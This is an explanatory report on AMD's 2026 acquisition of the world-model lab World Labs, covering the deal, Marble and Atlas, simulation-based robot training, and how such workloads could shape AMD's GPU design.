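# Why AMD bought World Labs, and what the purchase means for its competition with Nvidia

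## AMD, World Labs and the deal

In November 2026 Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), an American chipmaker, completed its purchase of World Labs, a San Francisco AI laboratory whose models generate and simulate three-dimensional scenes. AMD paid about $8.2 billion, all in its own stock. In its September announcement, AMD said that a team building new kinds of model can show it how the demands on its products are changing, and so help it design better ones (Gibson, 2026, *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute*). Analysts and the trade press have put more weight on competition with Nvidia, the market leader in AI chips, which sells software and models along with its hardware. On this reading, AMD bought a part that its own range lacked, a view reflected in the headline of Singal (2026), *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack*. Both explanations can be true. Improvements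 in AMD's future chips that came from the team's work would support the first, while sales to customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia would support the second.

### What AMD and Nvidia sell

The main product in this rivalry is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a processor with thousands of simple cores that do calculations in parallel. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in every computer, has fewer, more powerful cores that work through instructions largely one after another. Engineers designed the GPU to draw images for video games, where the colour of one pixel seldom depends on the colour of the next. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, also suit GPUs because they spend most of their running time multiplying large tables of numbers, and the individual multiplications can run at the same time.

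AI companies use GPUs for training and inference. Training means building a model from data. The computer feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous dataset. Inference means running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Training a large model can occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks, and the GPUs have to keep exchanging their results. Inference usually needs far fewer chips for each request, but requests continue for as long as the product is on sale, and users notice delays.

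To chip engineers, a workload is the pattern of calculation, memory use and communication that a program demands of a computer. Training and inference are different workloads even on the same model, and models with different designs also create different workloads. A GPU that suits one workload may spend much of its time on another waiting for data, which costs money. A chipmaker cannot adjust quickly, because it plans its coming product generations in a roadmap and settles a chip's main features years before the first one ships. AMD's engineers are therefore always designing for models that do not exist yet, a problem that AMD says World Labs will ease.

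Most buyers can do little with a GPU alone. They also need servers and networking that make many chips work as one machine, and software that lets AI programs use the chips. Increasingly, they want models they can run or adapt straight away. The industry calls these layers the stack, and a full-stack company supplies all of them, though companies use the term loosely. AMD was already describing its products as a full-stack platform in August 2026, before it agreed to buy World Labs. It did so in connection with its purchase of Taalas, a Canadian start-up that AMD (2026) called a pioneer in chips specialised for inference. The description, which IT-Online repeated, covered Helios (a cabinet of GPUs, CPUs and networking sold as one machine), Instinct GPUs, EPYC CPUs and AMD's software. Shrish Pant, an analyst at the research firm Gartner whom Singal quoted on World Labs, uses a stricter definition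 that includes ready-to-use models.

Software matters a good deal to AMD's competition with Nvidia. AI researchers usually write programs in a general framework, which passes each operation to a routine tuned for the GPU. For Nvidia's GPUs, those routines and the tools for writing new ones are part of CUDA. AMD's equivalent is ROCm. A program that uses only a common framework can often run on either company's GPUs. Code written directly for CUDA must be translated before it can run on an AMD GPU, and it may then run slowly until engineers tune it for that chip.

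AMD is "a distant second to Nvidia" in chips for training and running AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia rival AMD to buy industry pioneer’s AI start-up World Labs* (2026). In late September investors valued AMD at roughly $1 trillion and Nvidia at more than $5 trillion. AMD has come from behind before. It trailed Intel for years in CPUs, its core market, and its products now rank among the industry's best. It also has large AI customers. According to AMD's *AAI 2026*, a company announcement, OpenAI expected to start using its first Helios racks in the fourth quarter of 2026, and Meta had begun testing its own workloads on Helios. Nvidia pioneered bundling equipment and services with its AI chips so that customers could start work quickly, and it has lately used the bundles to reach buyers beyond the big cloud companies.

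### World Labs and its ties with AMD

Fei-Fei Li founded World Labs at the start of 2024 with Justin Johnson, Ben Mildenhall and Christoph Lassner. World Labs' *About Us* names all four, though some accounts, including Dina's *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'* (2026), leave out Lassner. Li is a computer scientist at Stanford University who led the creation of ImageNet, the database of labelled photographs that helped make today's AI possible. She headed Stanford's Human-Centered AI institute from its founding and was chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud in 2017 and 2018.

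World Labs works on world models, which represent a physical environment and predict how it looks or changes. Its own models generate, reconstruct and simulate 3D scenes from text, images or video. Li calls the underlying ability to perceive, generate and reason about 3D space "spatial intelligence". World models differ from the large language models that OpenAI and Anthropic build. Language models learn from text, whereas world models learn from data such as video, with the aim of capturing how objects move (how a ball bounces, for example), as Oreskovic (2026) explained in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*. Many in the industry expect this to be essential for physical AI, meaning AI that acts in or simulates the physical world, as in robots, vehicles and factories. World Labs had a product on the market, Marble, and released a newer model, Atlas, in September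 2026. About 70 people worked there when AMD agreed to buy it, including a robotics team that had come with its July purchase of another start-up, SceniX.

AMD knew the lab well by then, though accounts differ on how early the connection began. Li has described Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, as an early investor in World Labs, which could suggest that AMD, or Su personally, invested from the start. *Investing in World Labs* (2026), a post from AMD's investment arm, AMD Ventures, says the arm first invested in the Series B, but doesn't date that round. Start-ups label their main funding rounds by letter, so the name implies that other investors had already paid for at least one round. AMD is the better authority on its own investments, and "early" is still a fair word for a stake in a company that was only two years old when the post appeared.

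In 2025 the two companies began working together on the technology. World Labs (2026) described "a deep technical partnership" that started with training models on AMD GPUs and improving inference performance on them. Such work usually means moving a model's code to ROCm, finding the operations that run slowly and rewriting them. It gives the lab a second source of computing power and lets the chipmaker see how an unfamiliar workload runs on its hardware.

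In January 2026, Li joined Su on stage at CES, the annual consumer-electronics show in Las Vegas. They demonstrated Marble running faster on AMD chips live, according to *用时46天，AMD正式收购李飞飞创办的World Labs* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

A month later World Labs raised $1 billion. AMD took part in the round, according to AMD Ventures' March post and Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented AMD. AMD Ventures also wrote that World Labs planned to expand its computing on AMD's Instinct GPUs, and that the two companies planned to work with AMD's cloud partners on optimising workloads and on sales.

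Before any talk of a purchase became public, AMD already owned part of World Labs and had a working technical relationship with it. Nvidia also invested in the February round, alongside Autodesk, Emerson Collective, Fidelity and Sea. World Labs' website lists twenty backers, including Intel, so AMD's two main competitors in processors held stakes in the same lab. AMD's joint engineering work with World Labs went beyond a shareholder's role, though World Labs did not describe that work as exclusive.

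### The terms, the closing and Li's new post

On 28 September 2026, the companies announced that they had signed an agreement for AMD to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in stock. The deal was expected to close by the end of the year, subject to regulatory approval. AMD's only larger acquisition has been Xilinx, a maker of reprogrammable chips (Lilly, 2026, *AMD To Buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs For $8.2B*).

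World Labs sold itself partly to get more money and computing power. Li told Bloomberg Television that the company's need for computing power had grown with its ambitions. This was only seven months after a billion-dollar funding round, which suggests how expensive such models are to develop. Li also wrote that without a focused hardware effort "AI is hobbled in efficiency" and in scale. In its statement, World Labs cited a need for "getting closer to the hardware" and presented the sale as the natural next step after a year of joint work. Li and World Labs gave these reasons on the day of the sale, when they had an interest in presenting it favorably, but the reasons are consistent with the previous eighteen months, in which the two companies had drawn steadily closer.

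The deal closed on Friday 13 November, 46 days after the announcement, according to an amended Form 8-K, which American listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission to report important events. 张 took the date from that filing, as did 권's *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료…페이페이 리 앞세워 '피지컬 AI' 공략* (2026). AMD announced the completion the following Monday, 16 November, as EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026) reported that day, so some accounts date the deal to the 16th.

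AMD paid by issuing almost 15 million new shares to World Labs' former shareholders. If Nvidia still held its stake in World Labs at the closing, it received stock in AMD, its closest rival in AI chips.

Li is now an executive vice president of AMD and its chief scientist, and reports directly to Su. She remains a professor at Stanford. Johnson and Mildenhall continue to lead the World Labs team with her. According to AMD's press release, as relayed in Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026), the team will keep developing foundational models and will work alongside AMD's engineers, so that what the researchers learn about new models can influence the company's hardware, software and systems. The models may also reach AMD's customers. Su told Bloomberg Television that the market would have both open and proprietary models, and that AMD had already contributed some and would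 contribute more. World Labs, in its September statement, committed the combined organisation to "widely accessible open models".

Li spoke about her new job at a *Fortune* conference in San Francisco on 7 December, when she was still getting her accounts set up. She called the acquisition "quite a natural event" between two people who had known each other for years, and referred the audience to Su on what AMD had seen in World Labs. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Fei-Fei Li is settling into AMD*, described Li's work as part of taking AMD "from a chip company to an AI platform company", which is closer to the analysts' reading of the deal than to AMD's in its September announcement.

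## What World Labs' models do and what computing they need

AMD's explanation for the purchase assumes that World Labs' models have computing needs that other AI models do not. Whether that is true depends on what the models calculate, about which World Labs has published a good deal, though it has published less about the machines it uses.

### What counts as a world model

Companies use the term "world model" loosely, for programs with little in common. A June 2026 taxonomy on World Labs' *Research & Insights* page divides world models into renderers, which produce views of a scene; simulators, which predict how the scene responds to actions; and planners, which choose the actions.

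For comparison, a language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. It repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times to write a long answer.

Some world models, including World Labs' first product, Marble, generate a 3D scene as a file describing the shapes and colours of a whole place. A user can then move around the scene for hours without running the model again.

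Other world models predict the next camera view. They resemble language models more closely because they generate a sequence, using earlier pictures to produce the next one. But they must also account for the camera's movement and keep the place consistent, so that a door is still there when the camera turns back to it. The model must keep running for as long as anyone is exploring. Google's *Project Genie* creates the surroundings in real time as the user moves. Odyssey-2 Pro, from the start-up Odyssey, streams interactive video at 22 frames a second, according to eWeek's *World Models Just Got Their GPT-2 Moment*.

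Simulating how objects respond to action is a harder problem. The model takes the current state of a scene and an action, such as a robot's gripper closing on a cable, and predicts the state a moment later. While a language model can describe what happens to a pushed cup, a simulator has to calculate where the cup ends up, and a small error in the cup's weight or friction will put it in the wrong place.

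One system can do several of these jobs. In December 2024, Google's Genie 2 and World Labs' first 3D generator appeared within days of each other. Genie 2 generated each frame of a game from the previous frames and the player's key presses, so it did the work of both a graphics engine and a physics engine. *Game Worlds on Tap*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explained that World Labs' system made a 3D scene from one picture and left the physics to other software.

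### Marble

World Labs opened Marble to the public on 12 November 2025. The user starts with a text prompt, one or more images, a short video or a rough 3D layout. This input usually shows only part of a place, and Marble generates the rest. From a single photograph of a kitchen, for example, it must generate everything behind the camera. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) showed that the model can combine extra pictures of the back and sides into one continuous space, which leaves less to generate. Scenario, which offers Marble through its own platform, gives a range of two to eight photos for this kind of input in its help page *Marble by World Labs*.

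Users who want more control can lay out a room with boxes, flat planes and imported objects in an experimental tool called Chisel, then write a prompt that sets the style. After Marble generates the scene, users can edit it (World Labs gives the example of changing all the kitchen counters to black granite) or select an area for Marble to extend. They can also place several scenes side by side to make a larger one.

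Marble's most detailed output is a set of Gaussian splats, which World Labs describes as semitransparent particles. Each splat is an ellipsoid with its own position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. Splats are called Gaussian because their opacity fades from the centre outwards along a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve. Enough overlapping splats can look like brick, leaves or glass.

To draw the scene, the computer works out where each splat falls on the screen from the chosen viewpoint, sorts the splats by distance and blends their colours from front to back. Suppose the nearest splat is 60% opaque at a certain pixel. It supplies 60% of that pixel's colour. If the next one is 50% opaque, it supplies half of the remaining 40%, which leaves 20% for whatever lies behind. In general, if α₁, α₂ and so on are the opacities from front to back, the weight of splat number *i* is:

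wᵢ = αᵢ × (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

The computer repeats this for every pixel whenever the camera moves. The method needs no neural network, and a web browser can do it with Spark, World Labs' open-source renderer. The scene is also persistent, because the splats stay where they are when the user looks away.

Splats record only how a place looks. They have no weight, and a visitor can pass through them. A robotics newsletter, *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5*, called the result "a weightless world". Marble can also export a scene as a mesh, a surface made of triangles. One version is a coarse "collider mesh", which physics software uses to locate solid surfaces, but users have to get that software elsewhere. In a project with the simulation company Lightwheel, World Labs described a workflow in which engineers converted Marble's splats, loaded them into Nvidia's Isaac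 Sim and added robots, tasks and simulation-ready objects.

### Atlas

Atlas, which World Labs introduced on 1 September 2026, predicts camera views and can turn them into a 3D scene when a user needs one. World Labs plans to use it in future versions of Marble.

The user supplies some images and a path for the camera. Atlas assigns each image a position and direction in space, then generates new frames one at a time, using all the earlier frames, both supplied and generated, as context. Each new frame begins as random noise, which the network removes over a series of steps, a process called diffusion. Like a language model, Atlas produces a sequence one piece at a time, but it normally has to run the network several times for each frame. The final model has 14 billion parameters and was trained on sequences of up to 128 views at a resolution of 1280×720, according to the technical report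 published with World Labs' post *Atlas* (8 December 2026).

Atlas uses this one procedure both to reconstruct real places and to invent new ones. In an example from the launch post, World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the model produced an aerial view from a ground-level photo of a garden. The garden was accurate, and everything around it was invented. A second photo added the real cottage next door, and a third, of the main house, made the whole scene accurate. World Labs also reconstructed Stanford University's main quadrangle from between two and twenty-five ground-level photos.

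For games and robotics, which often need 3D geometry, Atlas can predict a depth map, an image in which each pixel records the distance to the nearest surface. Since the camera's position is known, software can place each pixel as a point in space. Atlas then fills the gaps and converts the points into splats, the format Marble uses.

Atlas can also work with moving scenes to some extent. Given footage of the same action from three to five phones, it can freeze a moment and move the viewpoint around it. In another demonstration, World Labs reconstructed two large spaces, each from 24 frames of a phone video, and generated what a simulated robot's cameras would record as it travelled through them.

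At launch, only selected partners could use Atlas. On 5 November, World Labs released Frameboy, a browser demo that lets anyone explore a set of ready-made scenes. It released Atlas through web apps and developer interfaces on 12 November, the day before AMD completed the purchase. World Labs plans to release Atlas's code and weights in early 2027, which would make it an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

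World Labs published two comparisons with the launch. The first tested how well video models follow camera instructions. Each model received one image and a sequence of one to three camera movements, such as a pan or a sideways track. Human raters from outside the company then judged which of two videos followed the path better. The raters preferred Atlas to MiniMax H3 in 75% of votes, to Google's Gemini Omni Flash in 81%, to Happy Horse 1.1 in 86%, to FLUX 3 in 93% and to Seedance 2.5 in 94%.

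The margins are large, but the test suited Atlas, which received the path as exact camera coordinates. The other models do not accept coordinates, so they received a description in words. World Labs acknowledged that better prompts might have helped some of them. The result is good evidence that numerical camera control works better than written directions, but the raters were not judging which model made the better-looking or more realistic video.

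The second comparison tested Atlas on 3D reconstruction against five recent open-source models built for that task. Each model received a few images and the camera positions, and predicted where in space each pixel belonged. The error is the gap between the predicted and true positions, as a percentage of the true distance. Averaged over seven public datasets, it was 2.53% for Atlas and 2.87% for the next-best model.

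| Dataset | Atlas's error | Lowest error among the five other models |
|---|---|---|
| DTU | 0.86% | 0.97% |
| ETH3D | 0.93% | 1.14% |
| KITTI | 6.00% | 6.02% |
| NRGBD | 0.65% | 1.05% |
| 7-Scenes | 3.78% | 3.93% |
| Tanks and Temples | 4.24% | 4.02% |
| ScanNet | 1.24% | 1.57% |

Atlas had the lowest error on six of the seven datasets, and one rival beat it on the other, Tanks and Temples. Its lead was wide on NRGBD and negligible on KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car. These are still impressive results for a general model competing with models specialized for the task.

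World Labs ran the other five models itself so that every model was tested the same way. This is fairer than copying scores from papers that used different settings, but it means the comparison depends on World Labs' own work. In September, the technology news site SiliconANGLE wrote that the real test would come when users could try to replicate the results. Outsiders have been able to try since November, but no independent benchmark of Atlas appears to have been published yet.

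### SceniX and training robots in simulation

World Labs bought SceniX, a robotics and simulation company, on 21 July 2026. When it announced the purchase, World Labs (2026) called robotics the field "where spatial intelligence becomes physical". SceniX brought a method for simulating objects that have weight and can bend and slide, physical properties that Marble's scenes lack.

A robot is controlled by a policy, a program that turns what the robot senses into movements. Training a policy on a real robot is slow, because someone has to reset the objects after every attempt and deal with the failures. Training in simulation is much faster, but a policy that works there often fails in a real room, where the light, the friction or the stiffness of a cable is different. SceniX's approach, known as real-to-sim-to-real, is to copy a particular real task in simulation closely enough that the policy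 still works on the real robot. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) explains how this is done.

Engineers first record the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task. They use these recordings to build an interactive simulation. Besides the room's appearance, the simulation must include estimates of each object's shape, weight and friction, and allow for things that deform, such as cables and packaging. To check the simulation, engineers run the same fixed series of movements on the real robot and the simulated one and compare how the objects move.

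Engineers then train the policy in many variations of the copy. They change the object positions, clutter, lighting, camera angle and physical properties so that the policy does not depend on one exact arrangement. The simulation also provides data that is hard to measure on a real robot, such as the precise forces at each point of contact. When a policy fails, the engineers can generate more examples of the situation in which it failed.

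Finally, they load the policy onto the real robot. World Labs reported that policies trained with no real-world data worked on several different robots. One used two arms to route a power cord around a refrigerator, another moved test tubes, and others plugged in cables or picked single pencils out of a pile. Each ran for an hour without human help. World Labs did not give the number of attempts or the success rate for these tasks, so it is hard to tell how close the robots are to commercial use.

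World Labs gave more detail on a second use, predicting which policies will work before anyone tries them on a robot. In its test, a two-armed robot had to pass a cube from one hand to the other. For each saved version of a policy, the team ran 2,000 trials in simulation and 100 on the real robot. In both settings, half the trials started with the cube in positions like those in the training data and half in new ones. Policies that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot, and failures tended to occur at similar cube positions in both. The published comparison covers only one task on one type of robot, but if the result holds for other tasks, a robotics company could discard most weak policies without using a robot.

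NVIDIA's *SimFoundry* also trained policies in automatically generated simulations and moved them to real robots without real-world data. Adding a small amount of real data improved the policies further, which suggests that simulation reduces but does not eliminate the need for real robots in training.

### The computing at each stage

These products use computers in five quite different ways, and World Labs has disclosed much more about some than others.

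World Labs says it trained Atlas from scratch on a large collection of images, video and other data, after building a series of smaller models. It also says each increase in computing brought new abilities. Atlas is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so it spends most of its time on large matrix multiplications, a workload familiar to any maker of AI chips. The launch post did not identify the chips used or say how many there were, although World Labs had already been working with AMD on training. Judging by how other companies train large language models, a model of this size almost certainly needed many GPUs exchanging results over a fast network.

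World Labs has been most specific about generating views, the stage where its models look most unusual. In October 2025 it released RTFM, a smaller forerunner of Atlas that ran at interactive speed on a single H100, one of Nvidia's GPUs. World Labs estimated in *RTFM* (2025) that simply applying current video methods to a far better version would require more than 100,000 tokens a second for an interactive 4K stream at 60 frames a second. A token here is a small piece of an image, and each frame would take roughly 1,700 of them. A chatbot, by comparison, only has to keep ahead of a person reading perhaps five words a second.

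Memory would also be a problem. At 100,000 tokens a second, an hour of exploration produces 360 million tokens, and World Labs estimated that keeping such a world consistent would require a context of well over 100 million. A transformer saves intermediate results for its context and reads them back for each new frame, so every frame takes more work than the last. How fast a chip reads from memory may then matter as much as how fast it calculates. RTFM reduced the load by retrieving only the frames recorded near the camera's current position. These figures are estimates for a hypothetical product, which World Labs used to explain why it needed shortcuts, not measurements of what its models use today.

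The Frameboy demo gives a better idea of present costs. It runs a version of Atlas that World Labs heavily optimised for speed, yet it reaches at most 15 frames a second. World Labs acknowledged in *Frameboy* (2026) that the demo depends on high-end GPUs in a data centre and is "not cheap" compared with drawing a scene on the user's own device, but did not name the GPU or give an hourly price.

Rendering a finished splat scene takes far less computing. World Labs has confirmed that its splats can run on the user's own device at high resolution and frame rates. The device's processor sorts and blends the splats, as in a video game, and no AI server is needed. A customer who generates a scene once in Marble and then explores it for a week creates very little demand for data-centre GPUs. Exploring the same scene through Frameboy creates demand the whole time.

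World Labs has described the results of its physics simulation but not the hardware it uses. Physics programs generally advance in small time steps. At each step they find which objects are touching, calculate the forces and update the positions. Robotics teams commonly run many copies of a scene at once on GPUs, and SceniX's thousands of variations would suit that approach, but this is an inference from comparable systems. Physics calculations involve more branching than those in a neural network, because what happens next depends on which objects have collided, and fewer large matrix multiplications. Simulating cameras also requires rendering.

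World Labs has disclosed less about running a policy on a robot than about any other stage. It named the robot arms it used but not the computers that controlled them. In comparable systems, the policy reads camera images and issues new movements at least several times a second, on a computer either inside the robot or nearby. A delay that would only annoy a chatbot user can make a robot drop what it is holding, and a mobile robot has to run its computer on a battery. The chip therefore has to respond quickly and use little power, so it needs to be a different product from the large GPUs that train Atlas.

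## AMD's case that a model lab will improve its chips

AMD's argument for the purchase begins with the claim, made in its September announcement, that demands on computers were becoming more diverse as AI expanded into reasoning, robotics, simulation and physical AI. World Labs builds models for several of these fields, so its researchers learn early what such models need from a computer. Having those researchers on staff would give AMD "deeper insight into how workloads are evolving", as Gibson reported, which it could use to plan future products.

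World Labs works in only some of the areas that AMD described. It does not build reasoning models, which are mostly language models that write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Its experience is in simulation and robotics, so the value of its insight depends on how much computing those fields come to use. AMD expects them to use a great deal. When it announced its latest investment in World Labs in March, AMD predicted that the most important systems of the next decade would be able to perceive, generate and interact with 3D environments.

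Su and Li discussed the reasoning in November at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin, while the purchase was still pending. Su called physical AI an opportunity worth hundreds of billions of dollars over the next few years, according to a Chinese transcript, 雷峰网's *李飞飞对话苏姿丰*. She said hardware takes many years to optimise, so a chipmaker benefits from knowing more about workloads and where they are heading. Su does not expect one kind of model to win. She thinks specialised models will often cost less, use less power and respond faster than the largest language models, and that computers will have to vary in size as the models do.

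AMD had used similar reasoning in August, less than two months before the World Labs announcement, when it justified its purchase of Taalas partly on the grounds that workloads were becoming "increasingly specialized". Both deals fit this view of the market, though it is a convenient one for a company that sells many kinds of processor.

### From insight to co-design

AMD described the benefit differently after the deal closed. In September, it had described knowledge passing mainly from the lab to the chip designers. In November, Su said in a statement quoted by Evertiq that AMD had to "optimize compute platforms and models together". Engineers call this co-design, which means developing models alongside the hardware and software that run them, so that each shapes the other. Li had made the same point in Austin, saying that modern AI requires hardware and software to evolve together.

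Suppose World Labs' researchers find that a new model spends most of its time moving data between GPUs. In the September account, they would tell AMD's engineers, who might put faster links in a future chip. With co-design, the researchers could also rearrange the model so that it exchanges less data. This would help much sooner, because the model would run faster on GPUs that AMD already sells.

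A model that researchers have fitted to AMD's chips is also a poorer guide to what other companies' models will need. AMD wants World Labs to show it where the whole field is going, and the lab can only do that if its researchers keep choosing designs for reasons that other labs share.

Only the emphasis changed. Li had already called for "close collaboration across model research, systems and compute" in September, and in November AMD still expected new model capabilities to guide its infrastructure, according to EconoTimes. But the broader wording makes the claim easier to satisfy, because AMD could count a faster model as a success even if its chips stayed the same.

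In 2024 AMD agreed to pay about $665 million for another model lab, Silo AI, then the largest private AI lab in Europe. AMD (2024) presented that purchase mainly as a way to develop models and software for its existing hardware faster. With World Labs, AMD has made the more ambitious claim that the lab's research will shape the hardware itself.

### Li's reasons and the promise of open models

Li's reasons for selling complement AMD's reasons for buying, but they concern what World Labs needs. Her complaint about hardware went beyond efficiency and scale. In a post quoted in *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li’s physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion* (Oreskovic, 2026), she wrote that for World Labs' purposes, AI without a focused hardware effort "remains trapped in the digital world". Robots need quick responses, and few people will explore a generated world if every minute costs too much.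 In AMD's announcement, Li said AMD would give her team "resources and engineering depth" and a chance to help define the infrastructure that future AI will need.

In Austin, Li said that many separate kinds of model were merging, including language models and world models. If she is right, what World Labs learns will apply to more of AMD's customers. It will also be less distinctive, since any lab that builds a large multimodal model (one that handles text, images and video together) will face much the same problems.

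World Labs also promised that the combined organisation would build an open "ecosystem" that runs from hardware to models. Outside developers run open models in ways the makers did not plan, and their complaints could show AMD's engineers which operations are slow. AMD can afford to give models away because it earns its money from hardware, whereas an independent lab usually has to charge for access.

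However, developers can also run an open model on Nvidia's GPUs. AMD gains sales only if the model runs better or more cheaply on AMD hardware, or at least runs there without extra work. World Labs has not said which licences it will use, and "widely accessible" could allow restrictions. At the December conference that Hinchliffe covered, Li said that "this world is big enough for more than one type of hardware" and that the same was true of models.

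### How a model's needs become a chip design

A chip has a fixed area and a limited supply of power, so giving more of either to one function leaves less for the rest. Engineers therefore need to know what customers' programs will do most. The MI455X, the GPU in AMD's Helios system, illustrates these trade-offs. AMD launched it in July 2026, before agreeing to buy World Labs.

One decision concerns number formats. A neural network stores its weights (the numbers it multiplies its inputs by) at a fixed length. Shorter numbers are less exact, but they take up less memory and need smaller multiplication circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip. AMD lists the MI455X's peak speed as 40.3 quadrillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers, 20.1 quadrillion with 8-bit, 5 quadrillion with 16-bit, and only 0.3 quadrillion with the 32-bit numbers that physics programs commonly use.

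World Labs' researchers could test whether 4-bit numbers are accurate enough to keep a generated wall straight as the camera moves along it. If they are, AMD has a reason to devote more of its next chip to 4-bit circuits. If robot simulation becomes a large business, AMD might want more 32-bit circuits instead. AMD already varies the mix for scientific computing. It says the MI430X can do up to 288 trillion 64-bit operations a second, compared with 5 trillion for the related MI455X.

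AMD also has to decide how much memory to give its chips. The MI455X has 432 gigabytes, up from 288 in the previous MI355X, and can read 23.3 terabytes a second, up from 8. That capacity is still small for the context of well over 100 million tokens that World Labs estimated a much better interactive model would need. Fitting 100 million tokens into 432 gigabytes would allow at most 4.3 kilobytes per token, even with no room left for the model's weights. Large language models often store many times that.

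Speed would be a problem too. Reading the whole memory once takes about 18.5 milliseconds, but a stream of 60 frames a second allows only 16.7 milliseconds for each frame. AMD could add more and faster memory, or World Labs could design a model that looks up only the relevant part of its context. Engineers and researchers who work together can compare these options before AMD commits to a design.

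When a model is too large or too slow on one GPU, several have to share the work, and the links between them matter. According to AMD's white paper on the chip's architecture, each MI455X has 3.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth to other GPUs in the same rack, compared with 1.07 for its predecessor. Up to 72 GPUs can share their memory, while the earlier design usually linked eight. A 14-billion-parameter model the size of Atlas would take up only 14 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, so it fits easily on one GPU. Splitting each frame among several GPUs might still be worthwhile to finish it on time, and faster links would make that easier.

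The white paper also describes a change that could help physics simulation. GPUs run threads (separate streams of calculation) in groups that carry out the same instruction at the same time. If threads in a group take different branches of a program, the whole group has to go through each branch. AMD cut the group size from 64 threads to 32, partly to reduce this waste. Physics simulation branches a lot, so a team that runs it every day could tell AMD whether even smaller groups would be worth the extra control circuits.

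Helios has one CPU for every four GPUs. The CPUs prepare data and coordinate the work, and a direct connection lets them read the GPUs' memory. If robot training left the GPUs idle while a CPU loaded scenes or calculated collisions, AMD might include more CPUs or a faster connection.

Some design choices involve small circuits. The MI455X has four engines for decoding video and 40 cores for decoding still images, which are useful when a model trains on footage. AMD's feature summary lists no circuit for compressing video. An interactive world model in a data centre has to compress every frame before sending it to the user. Another processor can do this, but moving the frames there takes time.

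Software affects speed as much as many of these hardware choices. A kernel is a routine that carries out an operation on a GPU. A well-written kernel can combine several steps and keep the intermediate results in the chip's fast internal memory, which avoids writing them to main memory and reading them back. New kinds of models often include operations that nobody has written a fast kernel for yet, and a model's designers are well placed to say which of those operations matter.

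These are examples of what World Labs could contribute, but AMD has not yet named a chip feature that came from the lab's work. AMD also has other ways to learn. It credits experience and customer feedback from four earlier generations for dozens of the improvements in the MI455X.

### A worked example

Chip engineers use a formula called the roofline model to estimate whether calculation or memory will limit a program:

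speed = the lesser of (peak compute) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Peak compute is the most operations a chip can do per second. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes it can read from memory per second, and arithmetic intensity is how many operations a program does for each byte it reads. On a graph, the formula gives a line that slopes upwards and then runs flat, like one side of a roof.

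The MI455X has a peak of 20.1 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second and a memory bandwidth of 23.3 trillion bytes a second, or about 863 operations per byte. A program that does fewer operations per byte is limited by memory bandwidth, while one that does more is limited by how fast the chip can calculate.

When a language model produces one token at a time, the chip reads every weight from memory for each token and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. An 8-bit weight is one byte, so the arithmetic intensity is 2 operations per byte. When a model processes 4,096 patches of an image at once, the chip can read each weight once and use it for all 4,096, which raises the intensity to 8,192. The table applies the formula to both cases and adds the time that one pass through a 14-billion-parameter model would take.

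| | One token at a time | 4,096 image patches at once |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per byte | 2 | 8,192 |
| Speed that memory allows (quadrillion operations a second) | 0.047 | 191 |
| Speed that the circuits allow (quadrillion operations a second) | 20.1 | 20.1 |
| What limits the speed | Memory bandwidth | Peak compute |
| Share of peak compute in use | 0.2% | 100% |
| Shortest time for one pass | 0.6 milliseconds | 5.7 milliseconds |

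Doubling the memory bandwidth would halve the time for the single token but wouldn't speed up the image patches. Doubling peak compute would instead halve the time for the image patches, with no gain for the single token. Switching to 4-bit weights and calculations would halve both times if the model still worked well enough, because the chip would have half as many bytes to read and could do twice as many operations per second. A chipmaker therefore wants to know what its customers will run before it decides how much of the chip to devote to compute and how much to memory bandwidth.

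AMD's recent choices have favoured programs that do many calculations for each byte. Between the MI355X and the MI455X, it raised peak 8-bit compute fourfold but memory bandwidth only 2.9-fold, so the dividing line rose from about 630 to 863 operations per byte. Whether AMD should continue in that direction depends on the mix of programs that customers run, and AMD hopes to learn more about that mix from World Labs.

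The example is much simpler than a real model. It counts only the weights, not the saved context, the intermediate results or the traffic between GPUs. It also assumes that the circuits reach their peak speed, which they rarely do. And Atlas needs several passes for each frame.

The comparison can also exaggerate the difference between language models and world models. A language model processes many tokens at once during training and when it reads a user's prompt, so memory is often not the main limit there either. When the model writes an answer, an operator can still group requests from different users and use each weight for all of them. With about 430 requests in a group, the MI455X would reach the dividing line between being limited by memory and being limited by calculation, counting only the weights. AMD did not need World Labs to learn that some AI programs are limited by calculation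 and others by memory.

World Labs can give AMD more detail about what generating worlds demands of a chip. One person exploring a generated world may give a GPU thousands of patches to process for every frame, so the operator can keep its circuits busy without serving hundreds of users at once. But each frame is due a fraction of a second after the last, and the saved context keeps growing. A chip for this workload might need a lot of compute and memory capacity, but how fast it reads the model's weights would matter less than for a chatbot serving a few users.

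### When the lab could affect AMD's products

How soon World Labs can affect AMD's chips depends on how early AMD settles the designs. In 2025, Su said that AMD plans a new architecture's "core features years in advance", according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Dr. Lisa Su*. She was talking about a gaming GPU, but AMD's plans for its AI chips suggest a similar schedule.

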